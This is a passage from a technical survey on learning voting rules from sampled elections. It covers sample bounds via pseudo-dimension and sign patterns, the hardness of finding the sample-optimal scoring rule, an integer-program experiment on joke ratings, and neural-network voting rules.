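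All these numbers grow as the margin shrinks. At a margin of 1% instead of 5%, the approval poll needs about 120,000 ballots. A theorem of Lirong Xia, cited by Bhattacharyya and Dey, shows that when voters choose independently from the same distribution, the margin under most common rules is very probably of order n or of order √n. In the second case ε is of order 1/√n, so 1/ε² is of order n and a poll saves little over a full count. A pollster who doesn't know the margin can estimate it from the ballots. For k-approval, *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) gives a method that does this to within εn using on the order of log(k/δ)/ε² ballots.

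*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) argues that the sample size should not depend on the margin, and looks for sizes that are also independent of the number of voters. It requires only that the chosen candidate have low distortion, so when two candidates are nearly tied, it hardly matters which one a sample picks. If a sample shows a majority preferring a to b when the true share is 49%, the metric bound from the earlier section, 2/p − 1, rises only from 3 to 3.08. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) uses sampled ballots to choose committees. It guarantees fair representation to sizeable groups with shared preferences, and the number of sampled voters it needs grows roughly as the fourth power of the committee's size but only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

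### Shattering and pseudo-dimension

A bound based on the number of rules fails for the class of all scoring rules, because there are infinitely many score vectors. *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests a rough workaround. A computer stores each score in, say, 64 bits, so in practice there are at most $2^{64m}$ rules. The resulting bound depends on the number format, which is unrelated to voting.

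A better approach is to count behaviours. The friends' class contains infinitely many values of s, but on the film and restaurant votes they produce only four outcomes, apart from ties at the boundaries. Pseudo-dimension measures this variety of behaviour. A class of rules shatters d utility profiles if there are thresholds $r_1, \dots, r_d$ such that, for each of the $2^d$ ways of labelling the profiles "above" or "below", some rule in the class achieves welfare of at least $r_i$ on every profile i labelled "above" and less than $r_i$ on every profile i labelled "below". The pseudo-dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d profiles.

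With thresholds of 5 for the film and 4 for the restaurant, the rows of the friends' table are, in order, below and below, above and below, above and above, and below and above. These are all four possible labellings, so the class shatters the two votes and its pseudo-dimension is at least 2.

This infinite class can't shatter three votes. As s rises from 0 to 1, each alternative's score follows a straight line, and with three lines the highest one can change at most twice. Three votes therefore allow at most six changes, which give at most seven labellings, but shattering requires eight. Ties add no changes, because a random choice between two tied alternatives has an expected welfare between theirs. The pseudo-dimension of the class is exactly 2.

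The standard theorem, which *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) attributes to Pollard (1984), replaces the logarithm of the number of rules with the pseudo-dimension d. In the version that Gupta and Roughgarden use, if welfare lies between 0 and H, then

$$t \ge c\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

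samples put every rule's sample average within ε of its true average, where c is a constant. The sample-optimal rule is then within 2ε of the best.

Shattering also shows why a larger d can force the designer to collect more data. Suppose D picks one of d shattered elections at random and then tosses that election's coin. The ballots are the same either way, but the voters care mainly about a on heads and mainly about b on tails. Each coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the designer doesn't know which. Because the class shatters the elections, it contains a rule that elects the better alternative in each, whatever the biases are. But samples from one election give no information about the coins of the others. Detecting one coin's bias takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, so detecting the biases of all d coins takes on the order of d/ε² sampled profiles.

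This argument requires the welfare differences in each election to be substantial. If the welfare above and below a threshold differs by less than ε, the designer can ignore the difference. Pseudo-dimension still counts such differences, so it can overstate the data required. Gupta and Roughgarden point out that the fat-shattering dimension, a variant that excludes them, is never larger than the pseudo-dimension and still yields sample bounds.

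### Shattering with binary digits

A class must contain at least $2^d$ rules to achieve $2^d$ labellings, so a finite class has a pseudo-dimension of at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. For k-approval, this bound is $\log_2(m-1)$. Although the rules differ only in k, Boutilier and colleagues prove that the true value is not much smaller than the bound. They construct elections in which the winners encode the binary digits of k − 2.

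The smallest interesting case has 17 voters and ten alternatives, of which only a and b can win. Eight voters rank a and b first and second, in either order. One voter ranks a first and b last. Four rank a last and b between second and fifth place, and the remaining four rank b last and a between second and fifth place. The other eight alternatives fill the remaining places and never get more than 9 points for the values of k used here.

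Elections X and Y differ only in the last two groups of four ballots. In X, b comes second on two ballots and fourth on two, while a comes third on two and fifth on two. In Y, b comes second on all four of its ballots, and a comes fourth on all four of its own.

| k | k − 2 in binary | Points for a and b in X | Points for a and b in Y | Winners in X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 00 | 9, 10 | 9, 12 | b, b |
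| 3 | 01 | 11, 10 | 9, 12 | a, b |
| 4 | 10 | 11, 12 | 13, 12 | b, a |
| 5 | 11 | 13, 12 | 13, 12 | a, a |

The last digit is 1 exactly when a wins X, and the first digit is 1 exactly when a wins Y. All four combinations of winners occur, so the pair X, Y is shattered for suitable utilities and thresholds.

The general construction uses d elections, $2^{d+1} + 2$ alternatives and $2^{d+2} + 1$ voters. In the election for the j-th digit from the right, b gains $2^j$ points each time k grows by $2^j$, starting from k = 2. Each time, a gains as many points, but $2^{j-1}$ steps later. The lead therefore switches every $2^{j-1}$ steps, as the digit does. When their scores would otherwise be equal, the one voter who ranks a first and b last breaks the tie in a's favour. The construction extends to more voters and alternatives without changing the winners.

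Each additional digit requires about twice as many alternatives, so the dimension grows as log m. For 100 alternatives and at least 129 voters, the dimension is 5 or 6.

The difference in utility between a and b can also be large enough for the coin argument. Among the voters who put a and b on top, half can rank a first and half b first. If those who rank a first care only about a and everyone else is indifferent, a's average utility is almost a quarter of a point higher than b's. If instead those who rank b first care only about b and everyone else is indifferent, b has the same lead with identical ballots.

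Boutilier and colleagues conclude that a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to choose k. With at least 2m − 3 voters, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The freedom to set all m scores separately raises the dimension to roughly m, up to a logarithmic factor, and the upper bound then requires counting the sign patterns of polynomials.

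## How counting sign patterns limits the samples needed

The class of all scoring rules is infinite, but Boutilier and colleagues used a theorem about polynomials to limit its pseudo-dimension. An alternative's total score is the sum of $s_1, \dots, s_m$, each multiplied by the number of voters who ranked the alternative in that place. Whether x outscores y therefore depends on the sign of the difference between their scores, which is a polynomial in these m variables. The theorem limits how many sign patterns a fixed number of such polynomials can have, and this limits how many different ways scoring rules can behave on a given set of elections.

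The sign-pattern argument appears in the learning part of both the 2012 and 2015 versions of the paper. In the learning problem, the sampled utilities are known and the scores are unknown, so the scores are the variables of the polynomials. The worst-case distortion bounds, where the ballots are known but the utilities are not, do not use this argument. Their proofs use averaging, harmonic scores and linear programming duality.

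### Warren's theorem

Given K polynomials in the same variables, each choice of values for the variables gives every polynomial a sign (−1, 0 or 1), and the list of these K signs is a sign pattern. There are 3^K conceivable patterns, but most never occur when K is large compared with the number of variables.

A polynomial of degree τ in one variable has at most τ roots, unless it is zero everywhere, so K such polynomials have at most τK roots between them. These roots divide the line into at most τK + 1 intervals. Signs can change only at a root, so each interval has a single sign pattern. Counting the patterns at the roots as well, there are at most 2τK + 1 sign patterns.

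Ten distinct lines through the origin cut a plane into 20 sectors, separated by 20 rays that meet at the origin. Each line is the zero set of a linear function of two variables that is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. The signs of the ten functions stay the same throughout a sector or along a ray, and no two of these pieces, including the origin, have the same signs. The functions therefore have 20 + 20 + 1 = 41 sign patterns, out of 3^10 = 59,049 conceivable ones.

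Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, proved a bound for any number of variables. It counts only patterns without zeros. Scores can tie, so voting needs the extension in Alon's *Tools from Higher Algebra* (1996), which allows zeros. It says that K polynomials of degree at most τ in ℓ variables, with K at least ℓ, have at most

$$\left(\frac{8e\tau K}{\ell}\right)^{\ell}$$

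sign patterns, where e is about 2.718. For the ten lines, τ is 1 and ℓ is 2, so the bound is about 11,800. That is a long way above 41, and the theorem is only useful when K is large. A hundred lines through the origin have 401 sign patterns, the theorem allows about 1.2 million, and 3^100 has 48 digits. The number of variables is in the exponent and the number of polynomials only in the base, so for a fixed number of variables the count grows like a power of K and not exponentially.

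The condition that K is at least ℓ is missing from the lemma as Boutilier and colleagues state it, but the formula fails without some such condition. A single linear function of 100 variables can take all three signs, while the formula would allow it less than one pattern. (Alon's proof needs only 2K to be at least ℓ.)

Warren's proof counts the connected regions that remain after removing from the ℓ-dimensional space every point where some polynomial is zero. No polynomial changes sign within a region, so there are at most as many sign patterns without zeros as regions. Warren showed that there are at most $(4e\tau K/\ell)^{\ell}$ regions.

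Alon's extension also covers sign patterns that include zeros. Choose a point for each sign pattern, and let ε be half the smallest non-zero absolute value that any of the polynomials takes at these points. Then replace each polynomial P with two, P − ε and P + ε. None of the new polynomials is zero at a chosen point. If P is zero at one chosen point and positive at another, then P − ε is negative at the first and positive at the second, so the two points lie in different regions. The other cases work in the same way. So there are at most as many sign patterns as regions, and doubling the number of polynomials changes the 4 in Warren's bound to an 8. In the example, each of the ten lines becomes a thin strip between two parallel lines.

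Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, had already proved the same extension and applied it to the VC dimension, the counterpart of pseudo-dimension for yes-or-no classifications. If p real numbers describe a classifier, and its answer depends on q polynomial conditions of degree at most τ, the VC dimension is at most $2p\log_2(8e\tau q)$. One of their examples is unions of balls. The class of unions of ten discs in the plane has 30 parameters (two coordinates and a radius for each disc) and a VC dimension between 30 and 525.

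The method is still used for choosing algorithms from data. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bound and Learning of Sparsity Patterns for Data-Driven Low-Rank Approximation*, describe a later general version. If a procedure has ν real parameters and branches on p rational functions of degree at most Δ, its pseudo-dimension is of order at most ν log(pΔ). A scoring rule has m parameters and compares fewer than m² pairs of total scores, all linear in the parameters, so its pseudo-dimension is of order at most m log m. Boutilier and colleagues had proved the same bound by a more specific argument.

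### From shattered elections to sign patterns

If the class of all scoring rules shatters $d$ utility profiles with thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_d$, then each of the $2^d$ ways to label the profiles "above" or "below" has a matching scoring rule. The proof shows that these $2^d$ rules produce $2^d$ different sign patterns on a small collection of polynomials, and then applies the theorem.

**The polynomials.** Within election i, split the alternatives into those with welfare of at least $t_i$ (call them good) and those with less (call them bad). Both groups must have members, because some rule achieves at least $t_i$ and another achieves less. For each good alternative x and each bad alternative y, take the difference between their total scores,

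$$L^i_{x,y}(\vec s) = \text{sc}_{\vec s}(x, \vec\sigma^i) - \text{sc}_{\vec s}(y, \vec\sigma^i).$$

This is a linear function of the m scores. An election with g good alternatives and m − g bad ones has g(m − g) pairs of a good and a bad alternative, which is at most m²/4, so the d elections give at most dm²/4 functions. Each election gives at least m − 1, so the condition in the theorem holds when d is at least 2.

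For example, in the previous section's film vote, the welfare of a, b and c is 2, 6.5 and 1.5, so with a threshold of 5 only b is good. In the restaurant vote it is 3, 2 and 5, so with a threshold of 4 only c is good. With scores 1, s and 0, subtracting each other alternative's score from the good one's gives 3s − 1 and 3 − 4s for the film, and 10s − 6 and 10s − 4 for the restaurant. The table gives the signs of these four functions for four values of s.

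| Score for second place | Film: b minus a | Film: b minus c | Restaurant: c minus a | Restaurant: c minus b | Film, restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | − | + | − | − | below, below |
| 0.5 | + | + | − | + | above, below |
| 0.7 | + | + | + | + | above, above |
| 0.9 | + | − | + | + | below, above |

Each of the four labellings has its own row of signs.

**Different labels imply different signs.** Suppose that, of two chosen rules f and g, f is labelled "above" on election i and g is labelled "below". If neither rule produces a tie, f elects a good alternative x and g elects a bad alternative y. Then x outscores y under f and y outscores x under g, so $L^i_{x,y}$ is positive for f and negative for g.

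Ties make this harder, because the rule then picks at random among the top scorers, and its welfare is the average of theirs. This average is at least $t_i$ under f, so at least one of f's top scorers is good, and less than $t_i$ under g, so at least one of g's is bad. But f may also have bad top scorers and g may have good ones, and then it isn't obvious that any sign has changed.

Some good top scorer x of f and bad top scorer y of g are not both top scorers under both rules. Suppose there were no such pair. Then every good top scorer of f would also be a top scorer of g, and every bad top scorer of g would also be a top scorer of f. Moving from f's top scorers to g's would therefore remove only bad alternatives, whose values are below $t_i$, and add only good ones, whose values are at least $t_i$. Since f's average is at least $t_i$, these changes can't bring it below $t_i$. But g's average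 is below $t_i$, which is a contradiction.

If y is not a top scorer under f, then x scores strictly higher than y under f but no higher than y under g. The sign of $L^i_{x,y}$ is then plus for f and minus or zero for g. If instead x is not a top scorer under g, the sign is minus for g and plus or zero for f, so the signs for f and g differ in both cases.

Whether the welfare meets the threshold can depend entirely on whether one function is zero. If the film threshold is lowered to 4, b is still the only good alternative. At s = 1/3, a and b tie with 5 points each, and the random choice between them has an average welfare of 4.25, above the threshold. At s = 0.2, a wins alone with a welfare of 2, below the threshold. The function for b and a is zero in the first case and negative in the second, while the function for b and c is positive in both. Warren's original count, which leaves out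 zeros, would not cover the first case.

**Counting.** The $2^d$ rules thus produce $2^d$ different sign patterns. The theorem, with K = dm²/4 linear functions and ℓ = m variables, allows at most $(2edm)^m$, and so

$$2^d \le (2edm)^m.$$

The left side doubles with every additional election, while the right side grows only like the m-th power of d, so d can't be large. The 2012 version by Boutilier and colleagues has ℓ = d at this step, while the 2015 version has ℓ = m. The 2012 value must be a mistake, since the bound would then be $(2em^2)^d$, which is larger than $2^d$ for every d and so wouldn't limit d.

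Applying the general method of Goldberg and Jerrum directly would avoid the tie-breaking step. It would use the score difference for every pair of alternatives, good or bad. The signs of these differences determine which alternatives tie for first place, and hence the rule's welfare and its label. This requires about twice as many functions per election, m(m − 1)/2 instead of at most m²/4, but the increase has little effect on the bound because K is inside a logarithm when we solve for d. With eight alternatives, the direct method gives an upper bound of 103 on d, and the method of Boutilier and colleagues gives 96.

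### How large the dimension can be

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the inequality into

$$d \le m\log_2(2edm).$$

For eight alternatives, the right side of the inequality is 96.2 at d = 96 and 96.3 at d = 97, so d can be at most 96. Boutilier and colleagues derive a simpler bound, d < 6m log₂ m, which holds for every m ≥ 3 and equals 144 for eight alternatives. For very large m, the original inequality limits d to little more than 2m log₂ m, so the factor of 6 is there to cover small m.

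A result by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors on learning from winners implies that the pseudo-dimension is at least m − 3 when there are at least four voters and four alternatives. For eight alternatives, this lower bound is 5.

The table compares these figures with an older bound of order m² log n, which follows from counting the distinct scoring rules for n voters. The last column leaves out that bound's unstated constant.

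| Alternatives | Lower bound, m − 3 | Largest d the inequality allows | 6m log₂ m | m² log₂ n for a million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 96 | 144 | 1,276 |
| 20 | 17 | 299 | 519 | 7,973 |
| 100 | 97 | 2,005 | 3,986 | 199,316 |

The older bound also grows with the number of voters, n. For eight alternatives, m² log₂ n is 638 with a thousand voters and twice that with a million. The bound has to grow because it comes from counting all rules that differ on some preference profile, and more voters make more profiles possible. The newer proof uses only the d elections in the shattered set. The number of voters affects the coefficients of the linear functions, but the theorem's bound does not depend on those coefficients, so the newer bound does not depend on n.

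The upper bound is probably far above the true value when there are few alternatives. With three alternatives and scores 1, s and 0, where s lies between 0 and 1, the previous section showed that the pseudo-dimension is exactly 2, but the inequality allows values up to 26.

Part of this slack is easy to remove. Warren's theorem covers curved surfaces, but the score differences are linear, and by an elementary formula, N hyperplanes divide ℓ-dimensional space into at most $\binom{N}{0} + \binom{N}{1} + \dots + \binom{N}{\ell}$ regions. Combined with Alon's shift, this formula gives at most 211 patterns for the ten lines instead of 11,800. We can also remove one of the m variables by fixing the last score at 0, because adding the same constant to all the scores never changes the winner. With both changes, the limit for eight alternatives falls from 96 to 64. The limit still grows on the order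 of m log m, because the base of the power still contains d and m.

### From the dimension to the number of samples

The standard theorem of the previous section converts these dimensions into sample sizes. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that, for any distribution of utility profiles, a number of samples of order

$$\frac{m\log m + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for the sample-optimal scoring rule to be within ε of the best scoring rule with probability at least 1 − δ. They also state that no algorithm can manage with fewer than order

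$$\frac{m + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

As in the previous section, ε has to be an error in welfare per voter. Choosing all the scores freely takes more samples than choosing k for k-approval, where order log(m/δ)/ε² samples are enough. With m = 100 alternatives, m log₂ m is about 664 and log₂ m is about 6.6, so a designer with few sampled elections may do better by considering only k-approval rules.

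The lower bound on the dimension doesn't by itself establish how many samples are necessary. Boutilier and colleagues choose utilities so that the two possible winners of each shattered election differ in welfare, and set the threshold halfway between the two welfare values. Their lemma requires only that the values differ, and differences much smaller than ε don't necessarily require more samples.

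There are shattered elections with large differences, though, at least when the electorate is large. For each place k from the second to the last but one, set up an election between a and b as follows:

- One voter ranks b in place k − 1 and a in place k.
- One voter ranks a in place k and b in place k + 1.
- All other voters put a and b in the top two places, half of them in each order.

The large group gives a and b equal scores. The two remaining ballots give a a total of $2s_k$ and b a total of $s_{k-1} + s_{k+1}$, so a beats b exactly when the drop from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$ is larger than the drop from $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$. Borda's drops are all equal, so it ties a and b in every one of these elections. In other score vectors, each drop can be slightly larger or smaller than the one before it, in any combination, and about 2m voters in the large group are then enough to keep every other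 alternative from winning. The scoring rules can therefore produce every combination of a and b as winners in these m − 2 elections. With eight alternatives there are six such elections, one more than the general lower bound.

With the same ballots, either a or b can lead by almost half a point in average utility. This happens when the voters who rank the leader first care only about it and everyone else is indifferent. The coin argument of the previous section then applies with about m coins, so the designer needs on the order of m/ε² samples.

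The sufficient and necessary numbers of samples therefore differ by at most a factor of order log m. Since log₂ m is 3 for eight alternatives and less than 7 for 100, the unspecified constants in the two bounds could easily matter more.

The logarithm comes from the counting method and may be unnecessary for scoring rules. For the related problem of learning a scoring rule from examples of its winners, bounds in Xia (2025), *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, show that the relevant dimension grows only in proportion to m. That result doesn't settle the question for sampled utilities, where the pseudo-dimension can be larger because a welfare threshold can put many different winners under the same label. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, credit this paper's sign-pattern argument as the inspiration for their work on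 electing committees.

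## Computing the best rule for a sample, and how it performed

With enough sampled elections, the scoring rule that performs best on the sample is probably close to the best one overall. But the sample bounds don't provide a way to find that rule, and finding it can be hard even with plenty of data.

In the friends' example, the designer had to set only the score s for second place. The average welfare jumped at a few values of s and stayed constant between them, so a small change to s usually has no effect and doesn't show which direction is better. With one free score, the designer can check every interval. With eight alternatives, fixing the first score at 1 and the last at 0 leaves six free. A hundred elections then contain 2,800 pairs of alternatives whose order can flip, and the corresponding hyperplanes can divide the six-dimensional space of scores into about 7 × 10^17 regions.

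For a fixed number of alternatives, the number of regions is polynomial in the number of elections, so checking them all takes polynomial time in principle. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the problem is APX-hard when the number of alternatives can also grow. In that case, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee welfare arbitrarily close to the best possible on the sample.

### The hardness proof

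The proof encodes a graph problem about independent sets in elections. An independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them. Piotr Berman and Marek Karpinski had proved a hardness result for 3-regular graphs, where every node has exactly three edges. Among such graphs with 284T nodes and 426T edges, it is NP-hard to tell those with an independent set of almost 140T nodes from those whose largest has barely more than 139T.

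Boutilier and colleagues build one election for each node and one for each edge. Only two alternatives, a and b, matter. In every election a has welfare 70T and b has welfare T, so the designer wants a to win as often as possible. The nodes are numbered from 1 to 284T, $d_k = s_k - s_{k+1}$ is the drop in score after place k, and D is the sum of the first 284T drops.

In the election for node v, 140T voters rank a first and b in place v + 1, and another 140T rank b first and a in place v. Together they give a a lead of 140T · $d_v$. One more voter ranks b first and a in place 284T + 1, which reduces that lead by D. The remaining ballots cancel out, so a wins exactly when

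$$d_v > \frac{D}{140T}.$$

The election for an edge between v and w uses similar ballots with the opposite effect, and a wins exactly when

$$d_v + d_w < \frac{D}{71T-1}.$$

To win a node's election for a, the designer must therefore give that node more than 1/(140T) of the total drop. If she does this for both ends of an edge, their combined share exceeds 1/(70T), which is over the edge's limit, and b wins the edge's election. The second node gained her 69T in welfare, but the edge costs her the same amount, so choosing neighbours never pays. Her best plan is to spread the drops evenly over a largest independent set. If that set has K nodes, the total welfare is

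$$30{,}104\,T^2 + 69\,TK.$$

For K = 140T this is 39,764T², and for K = 139T it is 39,695T². An algorithm that always got within a factor of 39,764/39,695, or about 1.0017, of the best welfare would therefore solve the graph problem.

The theorem excludes very little in practice. It doesn't rule out an algorithm that always achieves 99.8% of the best welfare, although Boutilier and colleagues don't offer one, and the true limit may be lower. The two cases differ by only about 0.0003 in welfare per voter, far less than the sampling error a designer is likely to accept. The elections in the proof are also unlike real ones. The smallest case, T = 2, has 1,420 elections, each with 565 voters and 1,703 alternatives.

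Two related problems have stronger hardness results. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (2016) studies how to find the scoring rule that best reproduces a partly known ranking, and proves that even approximating that rule is NP-hard. But in its experiments, well-known scoring rules recovered almost all of the known comparisons. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) splits the voters into two groups and studies whether any scoring rule gives both groups the same ranking. This problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can therefore approximate the smallest possible disagreement to within any factor, because it would have to find a disagreement of zero whenever one exists.

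### The integer program

Boutilier and colleagues compute the sample-optimal rule with a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Finding the best worst-case lottery for one set of ballots, as Ebadian and colleagues do, needs only an ordinary linear program. The sample-optimal rule needs whole-number variables because the same scores must be used in every sampled election, and each election's winner changes abruptly as the scores change.

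The main variables are the m scores, which must add up to 1 and never increase from one place to the next. For every sampled election and every pair of alternatives a and b, a variable $I_{ab}$ is 1 if a scores at least as much as b, and 0 otherwise. Two linear constraints enforce this:

$$n I_{ab} - n \;\le\; \text{sc}(a) - \text{sc}(b) \;\le\; (n+\gamma) I_{ab} - \gamma.$$

If $I_{ab}$ is 1, a's score minus b's must lie between 0 and n. If it is 0, a must trail b by at least γ, a small number that guards against rounding errors in the solver. So the program excludes any score vector that produces a lead between 0 and γ.

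An alternative wins, possibly in a tie, if all m − 1 of its comparisons are 1. When k alternatives tie, each wins with probability 1/k, and dividing by k would make the objective non-linear. Boutilier and colleagues avoid the division with another set of 0–1 variables, $Z_{a,k}$, which are 1 if a is one of exactly k winners. The election then contributes

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{k}\,\text{sw}(a)\,Z_{a,k}$$

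to the objective. When a and b tie in the friends' film vote, for example, both $Z_{a,2}$ and $Z_{b,2}$ are 1, and the contribution is 2/2 + 6.5/2 = 4.25.

For t sampled elections with m alternatives, the program has roughly 2m²t variables and 4m²t constraints. The number of voters doesn't affect its size, because the program uses only counts of how many voters rank each alternative in each place. With eight alternatives and 100 elections, it has about 13,600 variables and 25,809 constraints. All but eight of the variables are restricted to 0 or 1, and each extra 0–1 variable can double the solver's work in the worst case. For k-approval, the program is unnecessary because the designer can try every k.

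### Borda under uniform utilities

Boutilier and colleagues ran two experiments. In both, they divided the best alternative's welfare by the winner's, using the voters' actual utilities rather than the worst-case utilities consistent with the ballots.

The first test applied the Borda count to independent utilities drawn uniformly from an interval, the case in which Borda maximizes expected welfare. It used 1,000 random profiles for each of four settings: 3, 10 and 20 alternatives with 100 voters, and 10 alternatives with 50 voters. Borda's average ratio was below 1.01 in every setting, and its ratio never exceeded 1.1 on any profile, although its worst-case distortion is infinite.

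However, any rule does fairly well on average in this model, so Borda removes most of a loss that was already small. A winner picked at random would have an average ratio of about 1.05 with 100 voters and three alternatives, and about 1.13 with 50 voters and ten alternatives.

### Learning a rule from joke ratings

The second experiment used Jester, a collection of 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes by more than 60,000 people. The ratings run from −10 to 10. Boutilier and colleagues shifted them to a scale of 0 to 20 and treated them as utilities. The alternatives were the eight jokes with the most ratings, and the voters came from the 50,699 people who had rated all eight. The training sample had 100 profiles of 100 voters each, and the other voters formed 406 test profiles of the same size.

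Solving the integer program took 23.6 hours on what was then a modern workstation. When the solver stopped, the best solution it had found and its upper limit on what any solution could achieve were still 1.52% apart, so the learned rule may fall slightly short of the sample-optimal one.

The table compares its scores with those of three standard rules, all rescaled to run from 1 to 0.

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | Average ratio on test profiles |
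|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0 | below 1.009 |
| Borda | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 | below 1.009 |
| Harmonic | 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | below 1.009 |
| 3-approval | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0113 |

The learned rule mostly rewards first places and punishes last places, with little difference between the places in the middle. The worst ratio on any test profile was about 1.1 for the learned rule, Borda and the harmonic rule, and about 1.15 for 3-approval.

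The learned rule did slightly worse than Borda. Boutilier and colleagues attribute this to mild overfitting, meaning the learned scores partly fit chance features of the training profiles. Borda has no scores to fit, so it can't overfit. A hundred training profiles are far fewer than the theory requires. Even the simple bound for k-approval is about 4,500 profiles for eight alternatives, with error and failure probability both set to 0.05. The solver's unfinished search may also have contributed.

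The three best rules have very different scores but almost the same results, so this experiment can't show which scores are best. One likely reason is that every profile comes from 100 people drawn at random from the same population, judging the same eight jokes. The popular jokes are much the same in every election, so most sensible rules will elect one of them. Always electing the most popular joke in the training data might also have done well, without using any ballots from the new election.

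The ratios also depend on shifting the ratings. If the winner has an average rating of 12 on the scale from 0 to 20, a ratio of 1.009 means that the best joke averages about 12.1. Before the shift, these averages are 2 and 2.1, and the ratio is about 1.05. Ratings also measure utilities imperfectly, because one person's 15 may express the same enjoyment as another's 18. Boutilier and colleagues call their results "limited, and merely suggestive". The experiment still shows that rankings can be enough to find a nearly optimal alternative when the stakes are low and tastes come from one population.

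### Faster searches

*Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond* (Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei, 2026) presents a website and a Python package that search for good scores by simulated annealing, which gives up the guarantee of an optimum in exchange for speed. The method changes the scores at random and keeps every improvement. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes for the worse, but less and less often over time. Several thousand steps take seconds, even on large collections of real ballots. The user can maximize total utility, the utility of the worst-off voter or any other function of the winner and the profile. The package also includes an integer program.

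Optimized scores don't always do much better than standard ones. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) used annealing to reduce how often a rule violates a list of desirable properties, rather than to improve welfare. For one winner and seven alternatives, the optimized rule's violation rate on 25,000 test profiles was 0.8%, compared with 1.0% for Borda. But Armstrong and colleagues report that optimized scores did significantly better than other rules when the aim was for separate groups of voters to produce consistent rankings.

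Researchers have also asked language models to propose rules for participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects to fund with a limited budget. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026), the resulting rules produced more total utility than existing proportional rules and were about as fair. They also worked on larger elections than those used to design them.

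### Neural networks

A neural network can represent rules that no score vector can. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) distinguishes networks that imitate existing rules, usually to save computing time, from those that learn a new rule by maximizing welfare. Cem Anil and Xuchan Bao trained both kinds for *Learning to Elect* in 2021.

To learn a welfare-maximizing rule, they generated artificial elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 alternatives. They trained each network to identify the alternative with the highest welfare using only the rankings. The main networks trained on about 20 million elections (64 in each of 320,000 steps), compared with 100 in the Jester experiment. Artificial data make training on this many elections possible, but the resulting rule depends on the assumed distribution of utilities.

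The experiments used three distributions of unit-sum utilities. In the first, all utility functions are equally likely. Under "polarized" utilities each voter tends to care about one alternative, and under "indecisive" utilities voters have only weak preferences. The table shows how often one of the networks, a Set Transformer, found the best alternative in new elections. The last two columns use a measure of welfare that penalizes inequality between voters.

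| Utilities | Network, total utility | Borda, total utility | Optimal scoring rule, total utility | Network, with inequality penalty | Borda, with inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 68% | 56% | 65% | 66% | 58% |
| Polarized | 67% | 50% | 65% | 68% | 51% |
| Indecisive | 70% | 61% | 67% | 54% | 53% |

The optimal rule for total utility maximizes expected welfare, not the chance of naming the best alternative, which is why the network seems to beat it. Suppose that, given the ballots, there is a 60% chance that a is better than b by 1 unit and a 40% chance that b is better by 10. Naming a is right more often, but electing b yields 3.4 more units on average.

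For total utility, these distributions meet the conditions under which a scoring rule is optimal, so a network can't do better, and the experiment mainly confirms that it can come close. The columns with the inequality penalty are more informative because no theorem gives the best rule there. The network beat Borda in all three cases, but only narrowly with indecisive voters. *Learning to Elect* doesn't compare the network with a scoring rule optimized for the same goal, and early experiments by Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a new family of scoring rules may do well when equality matters.

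Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, changed the training goal. Their network assigns each alternative a probability of winning, and they train it to maximize the expected welfare of that lottery. In the example above, this goal would favour b. The network represents an election as a graph that links every voter to every alternative, so it treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and it can handle more alternatives than its training elections had.

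They compared this method with training the same network to pick the best alternative. They measured welfare as total utility, the product of utilities or the utility of the worst-off voter, and used both artificial elections and film ratings from MovieLens. When the network was given only rankings, training on welfare consistently produced more welfare, even though the other method often picked the best alternative more frequently. When the network was given the utilities themselves, the two methods did about equally well. These results favour training on welfare, but they don't show how much either network gains over a good scoring rule.

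Li and colleagues also let about 20% of voters misreport their preferences. Voters submitted numerical scores instead of rankings, and a second network learned which scores brought each strategic voter the most utility. Training both networks together made the voting rule more robust. When strategic voters knew only their own utilities, a newly trained group did no better against the finished rule than the group the rule had trained with. When they knew everyone's utilities, the rule was robust in six of nine settings. Voters who knew who would win if everyone were honest could still manipulate the rule, unless it continued training alongside them.

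## Learning a voting rule from examples of its winners

Few elections record voters' utilities. Records of ballots and winners are more common, and a learner can use them to infer the rule that picked the winners and apply it to new ballots. The aim is to reproduce someone's choices, without considering utilities or distortion.

Caragiannis and Fehrs give the example of a website that lists a city's top 20 theatre performances every week. For the first ten weeks, it collects visitors' votes and pays experts to pick the list. It then looks for a voting rule that would have turned those votes into those lists, and uses the rule instead of the experts.

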